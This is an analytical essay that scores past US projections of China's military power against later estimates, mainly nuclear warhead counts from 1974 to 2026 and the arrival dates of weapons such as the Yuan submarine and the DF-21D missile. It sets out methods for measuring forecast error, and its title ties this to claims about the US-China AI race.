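# The track record of net assessments of the US-China military balance, and what it implies for AI race claims

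## What a net assessment is and how its accuracy can be checked

A net assessment is a comparison of two sides' military power that weighs forces, doctrine, geography and trends together. The US Defense Department took up the method in the early 1970s to judge how the United States stood against the Soviet Union, and officials and think tanks have since applied it to China. They have judged how many warheads, ships and aircraft the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's main military force, which includes its navy and air force, has or soon will have. They have also judged how many years the PLA trails American forces and who would win a war over Taiwan. Many of the dates in those judgments have now passed, so the judgments can be compared with what happened. Claims about the US-China race in artificial intelligence tend to take the same forms, stating which side leads, by how many months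 and until what year. The military claims have a longer history, and far more of them can now be checked.

A net assessment compares a rival's forces with one's own, whereas an ordinary threat assessment describes only the rival's. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, defines the method as comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking, with four parts: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. He illustrates them with two invented countries. Green spends ten years buying combat aircraft but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy booms, it buys the munitions, and its neighbor Orange faces a much more dangerous air force with hardly any more planes. An analyst who followed the trends might have foreseen this. That analyst would also check Green's air doctrine for signs of a shift from defense to offense, and would note the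 remaining asymmetry, which is that Orange is still stronger on land and at sea. Scenarios carry the trends forward twenty to twenty-five years, and analysts often play them out as wargames, simulations in which people make each side's decisions.

Andrew Marshall, the economist who did most to shape the method, distrusted equipment counts on their own. In a 1966 paper for the research organization RAND, he cited the German attack on France in 1940, when the two sides had roughly equal forces but Germany won quickly.

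### The Office of Net Assessment

Before the office existed, a small group under President Eisenhower did similar work. Each year from 1953, it worked out what a nuclear war with the Soviet Union might look like. After its report of January 1956, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the war it described would bring almost total economic collapse and leave some 65 percent of Americans needing medical care. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had the group shut down in the mid-1960s because he thought it duplicated the work of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. President Nixon, unhappy with the CIA's reporting on Soviet forces, revived the function in November 1971 inside the National Security Council, the White House body for foreign and defense policy, and Marshall came from RAND to run it.

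The net assessment program nearly ended at the National Security Council. The council's memo *Program for National Net Assessment*, written when James Schlesinger was taking over the CIA, proposed giving up on national net assessments unless organized work began within a couple of months. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected that civilians should not produce military assessments at all. According to Skypek, the program survived because Schlesinger moved to the Pentagon as defense secretary. Schlesinger was a friend of Marshall's, and in October 1973 Marshall became director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a post he held until 2015.

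In memos from 1973, Marshall wrote that net assessors should offer a "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions." He wanted them to determine whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what caused it. *Net Assessment als strategische Analysefähigkeit* (Schäfer, Verbovszky and Schaal, 2026), a German literature review, likewise emphasizes understanding relative strengths over ten to thirty years rather than forecasting particular futures. This makes net assessments hard to check. Later events can show that a problem was getting worse when assessors thought it was getting better, but they rarely settle arguments about underlying causes.

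Marshall seems to have had modest expectations of the early net assessments. In a Department of Defense (1974) memo that he apparently wrote, he agreed with the message of a naval net assessment but called its measures "still rather crude" and warned that a moderately sophisticated critic could partly discredit them.

Outsiders can seldom make that kind of criticism, because most of the office's reports are secret. Instead, the public has testimony about them, much of it from people who worked at the office or admired it. According to CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a Washington think tank's defense of the office, a staff of about a dozen with a research budget of roughly $20 million foresaw in the 1990s that China would challenge American power, when conventional opinion expected China to settle into the existing order. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check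 how many of the office's other judgments from that decade were wrong.

The office's critics have had the same difficulty. In February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, doubting that the office was doing its job and asking for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007. On March 13 Hegseth ordered its closure. Breaking Defense reported in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* that his memo moved the civilian staff to other jobs, sent the officers back to their services, ended the office's contracts, and gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt version. The Pentagon later restored the office in reduced form. Schäfer and colleagues note that it no longer reports directly to the secretary, a reporting line that had been the main protection for unwelcome findings.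 Britain set up its own office in 2021, and Chinese institutes have done similar work since the early 1990s, scoring countries on "comprehensive national power," a measure that includes economic, technological, cultural and military strength.

### The Pentagon China report

Because the office's own studies are unavailable, anyone who wants to check American judgments of China has to use other documents: declassified intelligence papers, think-tank studies, testimony to Congress, and above all the Defense Department's annual report to Congress on China's military, also known as the China Military Power Report. That report is not really a net assessment, because it mostly describes China's side and either compares it only thinly with American forces or leaves the comparison to the reader. But it is official and long-running, and it includes dates and numbers.

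Congress created the requirement in section 1202 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000. It asked for a report, in classified and unclassified versions, covering both the present and the PLA's probable development over the next twenty years. The public sees only the unclassified version, whose figures may be rounder or more cautious than those members of Congress see. Anyone scoring the public version therefore grades its wording without knowing the classified estimates.

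The latest edition of the China Military Power Report appears to be the 25th, which the Pentagon released on December 23, 2025; no 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026. It runs to about 100 pages, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) notes that it concentrates on new developments and does not repeat analysis from earlier years. (The Trump administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) This makes the report's projections harder to score, because when a projection from one edition is missing from the next, the Pentagon may have withdrawn it or may simply have seen no need to print it again.

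The report is also slow to appear. Much of the December 2025 edition concerns 2024, including exercises in which the Pentagon judges that China tested parts of its options for invading Taiwan. A reader at the end of 2026 therefore has information that is about two years old. Publication need not take so long. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, March 2026) states that it used information available up to March 14 of that year. The Pentagon's lag delays scoring, because a projection for 2025 cannot be checked against a Pentagon estimate for 2025 until the Pentagon publishes one.

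### Estimates, projections and verdicts

The judgments in these documents fail in different ways, depending on what kind of judgment they are.

An *estimate* describes how things stand now, such as the number of warheads China has today. Better evidence about the same date can show that it is wrong, such as a satellite image of a previously uncounted base, a Chinese announcement, or an archive that opens decades later. Such evidence has no set schedule, so a wrong estimate can go unnoticed for a long time.

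A *projection* is a claim about how things will stand at a stated future date. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported the Pentagon's view that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. When the date comes, a scorer can compare the projected number with the estimate for that date, so every test of a projection depends on an estimate.

A *verdict* is a judgment about relative power, either who would win a war or how many years one side is behind. Only a war could directly test a verdict about who would win, and the United States and China have not fought one in the period these documents cover. Even a war would give only one result. If an analyst had put the American chance of victory at 70 percent and the Americans lost, the estimate could still have been right, because events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often.

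Verdicts about how many years behind a country is are easier to test, because they imply a date. An analyst who says that China is fifteen years behind in a weapon that the US Navy fielded in 1990 has in effect forecast a Chinese equivalent for about 2005. Verdicts about who would win a war can be undermined even if no war happens, because they rest on estimates and projections of things like missile numbers. If those turn out badly wrong, the verdict has lost its support, though it could still be right if the errors happened to cancel out.

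### Ratio error and date error

Two measures cover most of what a scorer can check. The *ratio error* is the projected number divided by the best later estimate for the same date, so a value above 1 means the projection was too high. The *date error* is the actual date of an event minus the forecast date, so a negative value means the event happened earlier than forecast.

An invented example shows both the ratio error and the date error. In 2010 an analyst writes that China has 40 submarines of a certain class and will have 60 by 2020, and that the first boat of a new design will enter service in 2022. In 2020 the best estimate is 48 boats, and the new design entered service in 2019. The ratio error is 60 ÷ 48 = 1.25, and the date error is 2019 − 2022 = −3 years. The analyst expected too many submarines and expected the new design too late, which is one reason a claim that analysts "overestimate"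 or "underestimate" China needs to specify which forecasts it covers.

The ratio error of 1.25 makes the forecast look better than it was, because 40 of the boats already existed in 2010. The analyst only had to predict the growth, and forecast 20 more boats when the actual increase was 8, which is too high by a factor of 2.5. Assuming no change would have given 40 boats, which is off by a factor of 1.2 and so more accurate than the analyst's forecast. A scorer should always make that comparison, because a force that barely changes is easy to project, and a good ratio for it is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

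Taking the ordinary average of ratio errors can also mislead. If one projection is twice the true figure and another is half of it, their ratio errors are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. That suggests a tendency to overestimate, even though the two errors are equal and opposite. The geometric mean, here the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1, which correctly indicates no overall bias.

If the new submarine had still not entered service at the end of 2026, the date error would be at least four years, but its final value would be unknown. A scorer who drops such cases keeps the weapons that arrived and discards many that came late or never, which will make it seem that China generally beats expectations.

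### Why a fair score is hard to reach

The most basic problem is that the "true" figure usually comes from the agency whose projection is being checked. In the invented example, the office that projected 60 submarines would probably also have produced the later figure of 48. If its analysts missed twelve boats in covered pens, the projection was exactly right but would be scored as an error. Analysts may also carry a fixed belief about how fast a Chinese factory works into both the projection and the later estimate, so that the ratio is close to 1 while both numbers are wrong. Estimates from outside government only partly solve this, since independent researchers often start from official figures. Agencies also revise their estimates for past years, so a projection's ratio error can depend on when it is calculated. The latest estimate for the target date is usually the best one available.

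Vague wording causes almost as much difficulty. The Inquirer reports that China "remains on track" for its 1,000 warheads, which could be a forecast that it will reach that number or only a description of its current direction. "The end of the decade" could mean 2029 or 2030, which matters when an arsenal is growing quickly. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) gives the Pentagon's conclusion that China continues to make progress toward its military goal for 2027 despite purges of its senior officers. Almost any outcome short of collapse would be consistent with that conclusion. Outside commentators are no more precise. When the Office of Net Assessment closed, *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, warned that the closure "could significantly alter the balance" between the two militaries, and because of the word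 "could", no outcome would refute the warning.

Some forecasts depend on assumptions, for instance that Japan will let American aircraft fly from its bases in a war over Taiwan. If the assumption fails, the forecast should be recorded as untested, but only if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. Otherwise, analysts could excuse a wrong forecast by adding a condition afterward.

A warning can also look wrong because leaders acted on it. Net assessments are meant to get leaders to act, and Marshall wrote in 1973 that the Eisenhower-era evaluations had had "considerable impact" on how top officials saw the nuclear balance. If an office warns that American bases will be helpless against Chinese missiles in fifteen years, and the Pentagon spends those years hardening the bases, the warning will look wrong even though it did its job. This problem affects projections of Chinese forces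 less than verdicts on the balance, because Washington controls American forces but has little influence over what Chinese shipyards build. Chinese planners can still read the public report and respond to it, however.

Finally, memory distorts the record. A fighter that flies years before anyone expected it makes headlines and gets into speeches. People forget a projection that was roughly right, and often a feared weapon that never appeared. A scorer can avoid this bias by choosing the series of forecasts before looking at the outcomes, then scoring every entry. The Pentagon China report suits this method because it has covered many of the same subjects for a quarter of a century, so a scorer can take each edition's figure for the same item.

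## Projections of China's nuclear warheads, 1974 to 2026

Warhead projections are a good place to start scoring because they come with numbers and dates, and US agencies have made them for more than fifty years. Most of the early ones came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and are public only through leaks and declassified files. This skews the sample, because the DIA's figures were usually higher than other agencies'. *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 2019, compares them. A list that included every agency's projections would probably show smaller errors. Hans Kristensen, who wrote the comparison, leads the FAS team that tracks the world's nuclear weapons and produces the main outside count of Chinese warheads, so the team both criticizes the official figures and supplies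 the count used to check them.

### Forecasts made from 1974 to 2001

In 1974 the DIA forecast that by 1985 China would have 60 silos for the DF-5, a missile able to reach the continental United States, and eight submarines carrying nuclear missiles. *On Projections* (Eveleth 2022) compares that forecast with what China built. China had fewer than 10 DF-5 silos throughout that period and only 18 by 2015. Its first type of missile submarine worked so badly that it built only one, and the next type did not become operational until about 2010. The DIA had therefore forecast 8 times the actual number of submarines and more than 6 times the actual number of silos.

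The DIA's analysts projected too large an arsenal, as forecasters of the Soviet missile force had in the late 1950s. They had little evidence of what China's leaders wanted, so they inferred it from what they thought would be sensible. They judged that a force below their lowest estimate could not survive an attack and would be useful only as a "psychological" weapon. Eveleth agrees that such a force would have been vulnerable. But Chinese leaders already thought of nuclear weapons as psychological weapons, and they were content with a force that the DIA considered too small to be worth having. A CIA office that reviewed intelligence reports criticized the estimate, and complaints from the CIA and the Air Force reached the DIA's director.

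Like the DIA, the US Pacific Command projected a high number. In 1972 it thought China might have 300 to 550 nuclear weapons by mid-1973. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1972 cincpac china assessment*, that is two to four times what unofficial experts later estimated.

The next long-range forecast from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) started from inconsistent estimates of China's existing stockpile. *Nuclear Weapons Systems in China*, a secret DIA brief from April 1984, put the stockpile at 150 to 160 warheads in its text but 360 in its table. A DIA handbook that November gave 420. The brief's analysts admitted that they had no direct evidence of the stockpile's size. They had listed the missiles, bombs, landmines and other weapons they thought China had or would have, and assigned warheads to each.

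For 1994 the list adds up to 818 warheads. Kristensen has given the 1989 figure as 592 in some places and 596 in another, a difference of less than 1 percent. In *DIA Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Forces*, on his website Nukestrat, he judged the 1989 projection to be 50 percent too high and the 1994 projection 100 percent too high. Those are ratio errors of 1.5 and 2, and they imply that China had about 400 warheads in both years. The errors may have been larger, because by 1999 the DIA believed that China had only 140 to 157 warheads. If that was also roughly true in 1994, the ratio error for that year was above 5. Under either estimate of the actual stockpile, a forecast of no growth would have been closer.

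The 1999 figure comes from *A Primer on the Future Threat*, another secret DIA study, which leaked in a book by a Washington Times reporter. The study projected that China would have 358 to 464 warheads in 2020. The Pentagon's 2020 report put the number in the "low 200s." If that means about 210, the projection was 1.7 to 2.2 times the Pentagon's figure. The forecast of growth was much further off, since the DIA expected China to add about 220 to 305 warheads and the official figures imply that it added about 60.

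Two years later, the Pentagon's 2022 report put the stockpile above 400, inside the DIA's range. The DIA's projection, made twenty-one years ahead, was off by a factor of about two in the number of warheads but only about two years in the date. When an arsenal is growing quickly, a small error in timing produces a large error in size. The DIA also expected American missile defenses to lead China to build more long-range missiles, and that explanation for the growth has held up fairly well.

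In December 2001 the CIA made a narrower forecast, covering only warheads on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) aimed mainly at the United States. It expected China to have 75 to 100 of these by 2015. China then had 20, each on its own DF-5. Most of the increase was to come from a new mobile missile, the DF-31A. In a 2006 study with the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the CIA had expected 40 to 55 DF-31As by 2015, the first ten of them by 2005. China did not deploy any until 2007. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen (2011) counted fewer than 50 Chinese missiles that could reach the continental United States, at most two-thirds of the CIA's lower figure with about three years left. By then, according to Kristensen's *Chinese Nuclear Modernization*, US intelligence had moved the date for about 100 missiles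 from 2015 to 2025.

The replacement forecast erred on the low side instead. Kristensen (2009) reported in *New Pentagon Report on Chinese Military Forces* that the DIA thought the number of ICBM warheads able to reach the United States "could more than double" in fifteen years. A few years later the agency said that the number of missiles, then fewer than 50, would probably more than double by 2025. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China now has about 475 ICBM launchers, and that over 300 of these may have missiles assigned to them, with more than 400 warheads. The forecast was technically correct, because "more than double" has no upper limit, but anyone who planned for 100 missiles was too low by a factor of about three.

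### Forecasts made since 2019

In 2019 the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, said that China was likely to "at least double" its stockpile over the next decade. He put the current number in the "low couple of hundreds," and the Pentagon's 2020 report put it in the low 200s. Later Pentagon reports put it above 400 in 2022, above 500 in 2023 and above 600 in 2024. On those figures, the doubling that Ashley expected by about 2029 had happened by 2021 or 2022, a date error of −7 or −8 years.

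Ashley forecast at least a doubling in ten years, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year. The Pentagon's counts rose from the low 200s to over 600, roughly a tripling, which requires growth of 25 percent a year over five years or 32 percent a year over four. If those counts are right, the stockpile's annual growth rate was about four times the minimum that Ashley forecast.

The forecast may have fallen short partly because its starting count was too low. FAS counted about 290 warheads in 2019, some 80 more than the Pentagon. A stockpile that doubles in ten years at a steady rate grows by a factor of 1.41 in the first five. At that rate, the Pentagon's 210 warheads in 2019 would become about 300 by 2024, and the FAS count of 290 would become about 410. The Pentagon's figure for 2024 was a little over 600, about 300 more than the first projection and about 190 more than the second.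 A low starting count could therefore explain somewhat more than a third of the shortfall. The rest looks like real growth, because going from 290 to 600 in five years still takes an increase of about 16 percent a year.

The Pentagon raised its projections sharply in response to the faster growth. In its 2021 report, it forecast up to 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030 (Erickson 2021, *The Pentagon’s 2021 China Military Power Report*). It also expected China to have roughly 200 warheads by about 2027 on land-based missiles that could threaten the United States. FAS now counts over 400 such warheads, about twice the forecast. Excluding those whose existence is most in doubt, the total is about 250, a quarter above the forecast.

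In 2022 the Pentagon added that China might have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it hasn't printed that number since. Reporters asked a senior defense official about the omission in December 2024 (Kuramitsu 2025, *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*). The official still expected growth to 2035 "in line with the previous estimates," but added that China might not yet have decided what it wanted its force to look like by then. Since the Pentagon hasn't withdrawn the projection, a scorer in 2035 should count it.

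As Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, the latest edition of the Pentagon's report put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and said that China was producing warheads more slowly than in previous years, but kept the forecast of more than 1,000 by 2030. Reaching 1,000 from about 610 at the end of 2024 would require adding 65 warheads a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, or 78 a year if it is the start.

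China seems to have managed that pace before, since the Pentagon's figures rose by about 100 a year between its 2022 and 2024 reports. Growth has been much slower lately, with FAS estimating about 600 warheads in March 2025 and about 620 in 2026. If China added only 20 a year, it would have about 700 in 2030, and the Pentagon's forecast would be too high by a factor of about 1.4. Korda nevertheless thinks China's expansion over the past five years makes the 1,000 figure "increasingly plausible."

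President Trump went further on November 20, 2026. "They'll catch us within 10 years," he said, according to the Associated Press' *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026). FAS estimates the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads. If he meant that China would match that number, it would have to add more than 300 warheads a year, about three times its fastest recent pace. Even the projection of 1,500 by 2035, which appears to have been abandoned, is less than half the American total.

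The table sets out the series. Where the target date has not arrived, the last column compares the projection with the latest count.

| Forecaster and year | Subject and target date | Projected | Later figure | Source of later figure | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, 1974 | DF-5 silos, 1985 | 60 | fewer than 10 | Eveleth | above 6 |
| DIA, 1974 | Missile submarines, 1985 | 8 | 1 | Eveleth | 8 |
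| DIA, 1984 | Warheads, 1989 | 592 or 596 | about 400 | Nukestrat | 1.5 |
| DIA, 1984 | Warheads, 1994 | 818 | about 400 | Nukestrat | 2 |
| DIA, 1999 | Warheads, 2020 | 358 to 464 | low 200s | Kristensen and colleagues | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| CIA, 2001 | ICBM warheads aimed mainly at the US, 2015 | 75 to 100 | fewer than 50 missiles in 2011 | Kristensen | above 1.5 on the 2011 count |
| DIA, about 2012 | ICBMs able to reach the US, 2025 | more than double, so about 100 or more | over 300 in 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues | about 0.3 |
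| DIA, 2019 | Warheads, 2029 | at least double, so about 420 or more | about 620 in 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues | 0.7 so far |
| Pentagon, 2021 | ICBM warheads able to reach the US, 2027 | roughly 200 | over 400 in 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues | below 0.5 so far (0.8 without the doubtful warheads) |
| Pentagon, 2021 | Warheads, 2027 | up to 700 | about 620 in 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues | open |
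| Pentagon, 2021 | Warheads, 2030 | at least 1,000 | about 620 in 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues | open |
| Pentagon, 2022 | Warheads, 2035 | about 1,500 | about 620 in 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues | open |

Every projection from 2001 or earlier was too high. The later ones that can already be partly checked have been too low, though two of them gave only a minimum. Analysts disagree about whether errors like these amount to a general bias toward high or low estimates.

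### How analysts build a projection

In the oldest method, an analyst counts China's launchers (missiles, submarines and bombers), adds those it seems likely to build, and multiplies each by the number of warheads it would carry. This is easiest for submarines. In 2021 the Pentagon counted six missile submarines with up to twelve missiles each, which makes up to 72 warheads at one per missile.

Warheads in silos are much harder to count, because a satellite image doesn't show what is inside a silo. Since 2020 China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. If the silos are empty, they add nothing to the stockpile. If each holds a missile with one warhead, they add 320 warheads, and if each missile carries three, they add 960, more than the whole current stockpile. China could also move a small number of missiles among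 many silos so that an attacker has to aim at all of them. In 2022 Eveleth thought the silos might hold no warheads, or 36, or 3,600.

A second method estimates the most warheads China could make from its stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, since each modern warhead needs both. Kristensen used this method in 2011, and his figures imply 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium and 15 to 25 kilograms of enriched uranium per warhead. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimated at the time that China had about 1.8 tons of plutonium left for weapons, enough for 450 to 600 warheads.

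By the current count, China has already passed that ceiling. The panel's estimate of its plutonium rose to about 2.9 tons in 2023, which on the same assumptions is enough for about 725 to 970 warheads. China doesn't seem to have made more, since it reportedly stopped producing weapon-grade plutonium in the 1980s. Kristensen also thought in 2011 that China probably made only enough tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear warheads, to maintain about 300 weapons, and the stockpile has since grown to twice that size. Limits on material can rule out wild claims, but they have been a poor guide to how many warheads China would build.

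Fissile material could still limit China's arsenal after 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think present stocks could support about 1,000 warheads, and that a much larger arsenal would require new production. China is building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu that by some estimates could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for roughly 80 to 110 warheads. China says the reactors are civilian, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make weapon material. The Pentagon judged in its latest report that the first reactor was probably still being tested, but Korda has seen recent satellite images suggesting it may be running. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, considers fissile material a weaker limit than analysts often assume.

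The third method extends a past trend in a straight line. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon assumed China would keep adding warheads at its 2019 to 2023 rate. Going from 210 in 2019 to 500 in 2023 is about 73 a year. Seven more years at that pace gives about 1,010 in 2030, very close to the Pentagon's number. Another five years gives about 1,370 in 2035, somewhat short of the Pentagon's 1,500, though the 2023 figure was "more than 500", so the starting point could have been higher.

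This can't be the full explanation, because the Pentagon first published the 1,000 figure in 2021, before it had counts for 2022 and 2023. Perhaps analysts had evidence of planned missile deployments, and the line happened to agree with it. But if the number is based mainly on the line, the forecast contains no information about whether China will speed up or slow down, and China has apparently done both since 2019.

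All three methods leave out what China's leaders are trying to achieve. In 1984 the DIA's analysts wrote that Chinese perceptions of need, not the supply of nuclear materials, limited the stockpile, but they still projected that it would more than double. Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, argues that the size of the force has always followed the leadership's view of its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it judged its force sufficient and stopped building. After 2011 it came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016.

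If Zhang is right, American analysts overestimated China's arsenal for decades because they expected China to want a force able to survive an American or Soviet attack, before it wanted one enough to pay for it. The later underestimates came after China had changed its mind. Evidence for such an explanation is easier to assemble afterward than in advance, and Zhang's account has not yet been tested by a prediction. But it implies that the eventual size of the force depends heavily on what missile defenses the United States builds, which no extrapolation from past warhead counts takes into account.

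### Why FAS can't reproduce the Pentagon's count

Recent forecasts have to be scored against the current number of warheads, which outsiders can't fully confirm. The FAS total of 620 consists of about 409 warheads for ICBMs, 100 for regional missiles, 72 for submarines, 20 for bombers and 19 for weapons that are still entering service. The total exceeds 600 only because Kristensen and colleagues assign up to 160 warheads to the new desert silos. Without those, the force they can observe would account for about 460.

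The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. The FAS researchers examined images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading. In the spring of 2024 they did see covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but these were too low for loading a missile and fit better with repairs to faulty silo lids. Korda acknowledges that the Pentagon may be relying on agents or intercepted communications. The warheads may also exist outside the silos, since FAS believes that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles and has made a significant number for missiles it has yet to field.

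Ashley's 2019 forecast was either much too low or nearly right, depending on whether the disputed 160 warheads exist. If the stockpile had grown 7 percent a year from FAS's figure of 290 in 2019, it would be about 470 in 2026, almost exactly the 460 that FAS can account for without the new silos. FAS includes the disputed warheads in its total, and the Pentagon's evidence for them is probably better than what commercial satellites offer, but nobody outside government can check it.

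*China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also counts 620 warheads. But Kristensen and colleagues warn that such counts often build on one another, so this agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

### How the outside critics did

Some outsiders have been much further off than the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recorded old unofficial estimates that China might have had 875 weapons by 1980 and around 2,000 by the mid-1990s. The second figure came from assuming that factories had produced 75 a year through the 1980s. In 2011 a Georgetown University project studying the tunnels where China hides missiles suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons, 12.5 times the roughly 240 that FAS estimated at the time.

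Kristensen rebutted the Georgetown study within days. At 3 to 4 kilograms each, 3,000 warheads would have needed 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, and China had less than 2. The students and their professor had also included conventionally armed short-range missiles in their count. They had identified one valley near Kunming as a base for the DF-31 missile, but Kristensen laid the outline of a launcher over the satellite image and showed that the launcher couldn't have made the turns. The following year, the general in charge of American nuclear forces also rejected the claim that China had hundreds or thousands more warheads than US intelligence believed. Nothing since has supported the Georgetown number, and China's stockpile is still only about a fifth of it.

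The critics did worse at judging how fast the stockpile would grow. In January 2018, *modernizing from behind*, a paper from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which favors arms control, described China's nuclear improvements as "steady but slow." That was a fair summary of the previous fifty years, but on Zhang's dating, China had settled the scale of its expansion at least a year earlier.

In 2019, Kristensen responded to Ashley by reviewing the DIA's old projections, including those of 1984 and 1999. He concluded that, given the agency's record of worst-case predictions, "there are good reasons to be skeptical" about the doubling that Ashley had predicted. He described ways it could happen, for example through more launchers and several warheads on some missiles, and he thought that China's leaders had clearly decided they needed more weapons. His own team's count then rose from 290 to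 about 600 in less than six years, little more than half the time that Ashley had allowed.

Kristensen discounted the DIA's new forecast because its old ones had been too high. Those had failed because China chose to keep its arsenal small, and by 2019 it had probably stopped making that choice. It would have been better to ask why the earlier projections were wrong and whether that reason still held. In 2019 an outsider had little evidence of a change, because China did not begin work on the three silo fields until the following year. Outside researchers, including Kristensen's own team, found the fields on commercial satellite images in 2021 and made them public.

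## Forecasts of when new Chinese weapons would appear

Most forecasts about a new weapon give a year rather than a quantity, so the date error is the best measure of their accuracy. This error is hard to measure because a weapon arrives in stages over many years, and forecasters often don't specify which stage they mean.

The first stage of an aircraft's development that outsiders see is usually the *first flight* of a prototype, which shows that the design can fly but little about its radar, engines or weapons. *Initial operating capability* (IOC) comes years later, when a first unit has enough aircraft and trained crews to use the weapon in a basic way. *Useful numbers* come later still, when China has enough of the aircraft to change how a war would go. Ships pass through similar stages, from launch to commissioning to a full class of vessels. Governments may also announce that a weapon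 has "entered service" before or after it reaches IOC.

Mixing these stages makes some accurate forecasts look wrong and some wrong ones look accurate. Suppose an analyst writes in 2010 that a fighter will reach IOC in 2020, and a prototype flies in 2013. A newspaper that compares the two dates will report that the fighter came seven years early, although it may still reach IOC in 2020. Conversely, if an analyst expects units to have a missile by 2015 and China test-fires one in 2014, the forecast looks right, but units may not get the missile until 2020.

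### Four supposed surprises

*Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson, 2012) examines whether Americans habitually underestimate how fast China develops weapons. Chang and Dotson worked for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. They used only open sources, mainly Pentagon reports, testimony to Congress, Chinese government papers, and press and scholarly articles, so they could not credit an agency for a correct classified forecast. They studied four weapons that people had described as surprises and found "no universal trends" in the government's published analysis.

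The study's choice of weapons limits what it can show. It included only weapons whose appearance came as a surprise, which excluded any that appeared later than forecast or not at all.

The Yuan, a diesel-electric attack submarine, is the clearest surprise of the four. In its 2003 report, the Pentagon expected China's diesel attack submarines in 2010 to belong to three existing types, the Ming, the Song and the Russian-designed Kilo. In July 2004 a photograph of a finished Yuan appeared on the Chinese internet. The first boat entered service in about 2006, and by 2010 China had four. The Pentagon had not published a date for the Yuan, so there is no date error to measure, and anyone who scores only dated forecasts will miss failures like this one.

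Intelligence officials seem to have agreed that missing the Yuan was a failure. The Washington Times (2005) reported on a classified review, by current and former officials, of Chinese military developments that US agencies had missed over the previous decade. The review listed more than a dozen, including the Yuan, which the agencies had not noticed until photographs of it appeared. But in 2002 the Pentagon had hinted that newer Chinese submarines might use air-independent propulsion, which lets a diesel submarine stay underwater for up to several weeks. American analysts may therefore have known about some of the Yuan's technology before they knew the submarine existed.

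Even after the Yuan submarine appeared, the date it entered service depended on the standard used. In 2008 the Pentagon wrote that the Yuan would be ready for service by 2010, but Jane's, a publisher of military reference works, dates the first boat's commissioning to 2006. The Pentagon may have meant later boats, the next two of which entered service in 2009.

The SC-19, an anti-satellite missile, was much less of a surprise. On January 11, 2007, China used one to destroy an old Chinese weather satellite about 530 miles above the Earth. The Pentagon had forecast in 2003 that China would field an anti-satellite system between 2005 and 2010, and in 2004 that tests would begin soon. American analysts also knew about all four of China's tests between September 2004 and January 2007. Some experts outside government had been more doubtful, partly because China's diplomats kept condemning weapons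 in space.

Chang and Dotson count the SC-19 as anticipated, which is fair for the test. But the 2003 forecast was about fielding the weapon, so a successful test alone can't confirm it. Six weeks after the test, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it would allow China to deploy such a system "eventually."

The DF-21D is a ballistic missile designed to hit moving ships, especially American aircraft carriers, at a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers. The US Office of Naval Intelligence publicly discussed China's interest in such a missile in 2004, but the government never published a date. In September 2009 Mark Stokes, an analyst at a private think tank, described a Chinese plan to have a rudimentary version by the end of 2010. Chang and Dotson's chronology, citing Stokes's study, puts the expected initial operational capability (IOC) at 2012. In December 2010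 Admiral Robert Willard, who led the US Pacific Command, announced that the missile had reached IOC. The date error is −2 years against the 2012 date, meaning the missile arrived early, and zero against the 2010 plan.

Willard also used a generous standard for IOC. China had tested the DF-21D over land but never over water against a moving target, and in July 2011 the chief of the PLA's general staff said it was still in development. Vice Admiral David Dorsett, the head of US Navy intelligence, thought the chance of hitting a carrier with a ballistic missile was "pretty remote," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *We underestimated China, US official says after reports of J-20 stealth fighter*. If IOC requires a missile that can probably hit a ship, the DF-21D reached it after December 2010, and perhaps after 2012.

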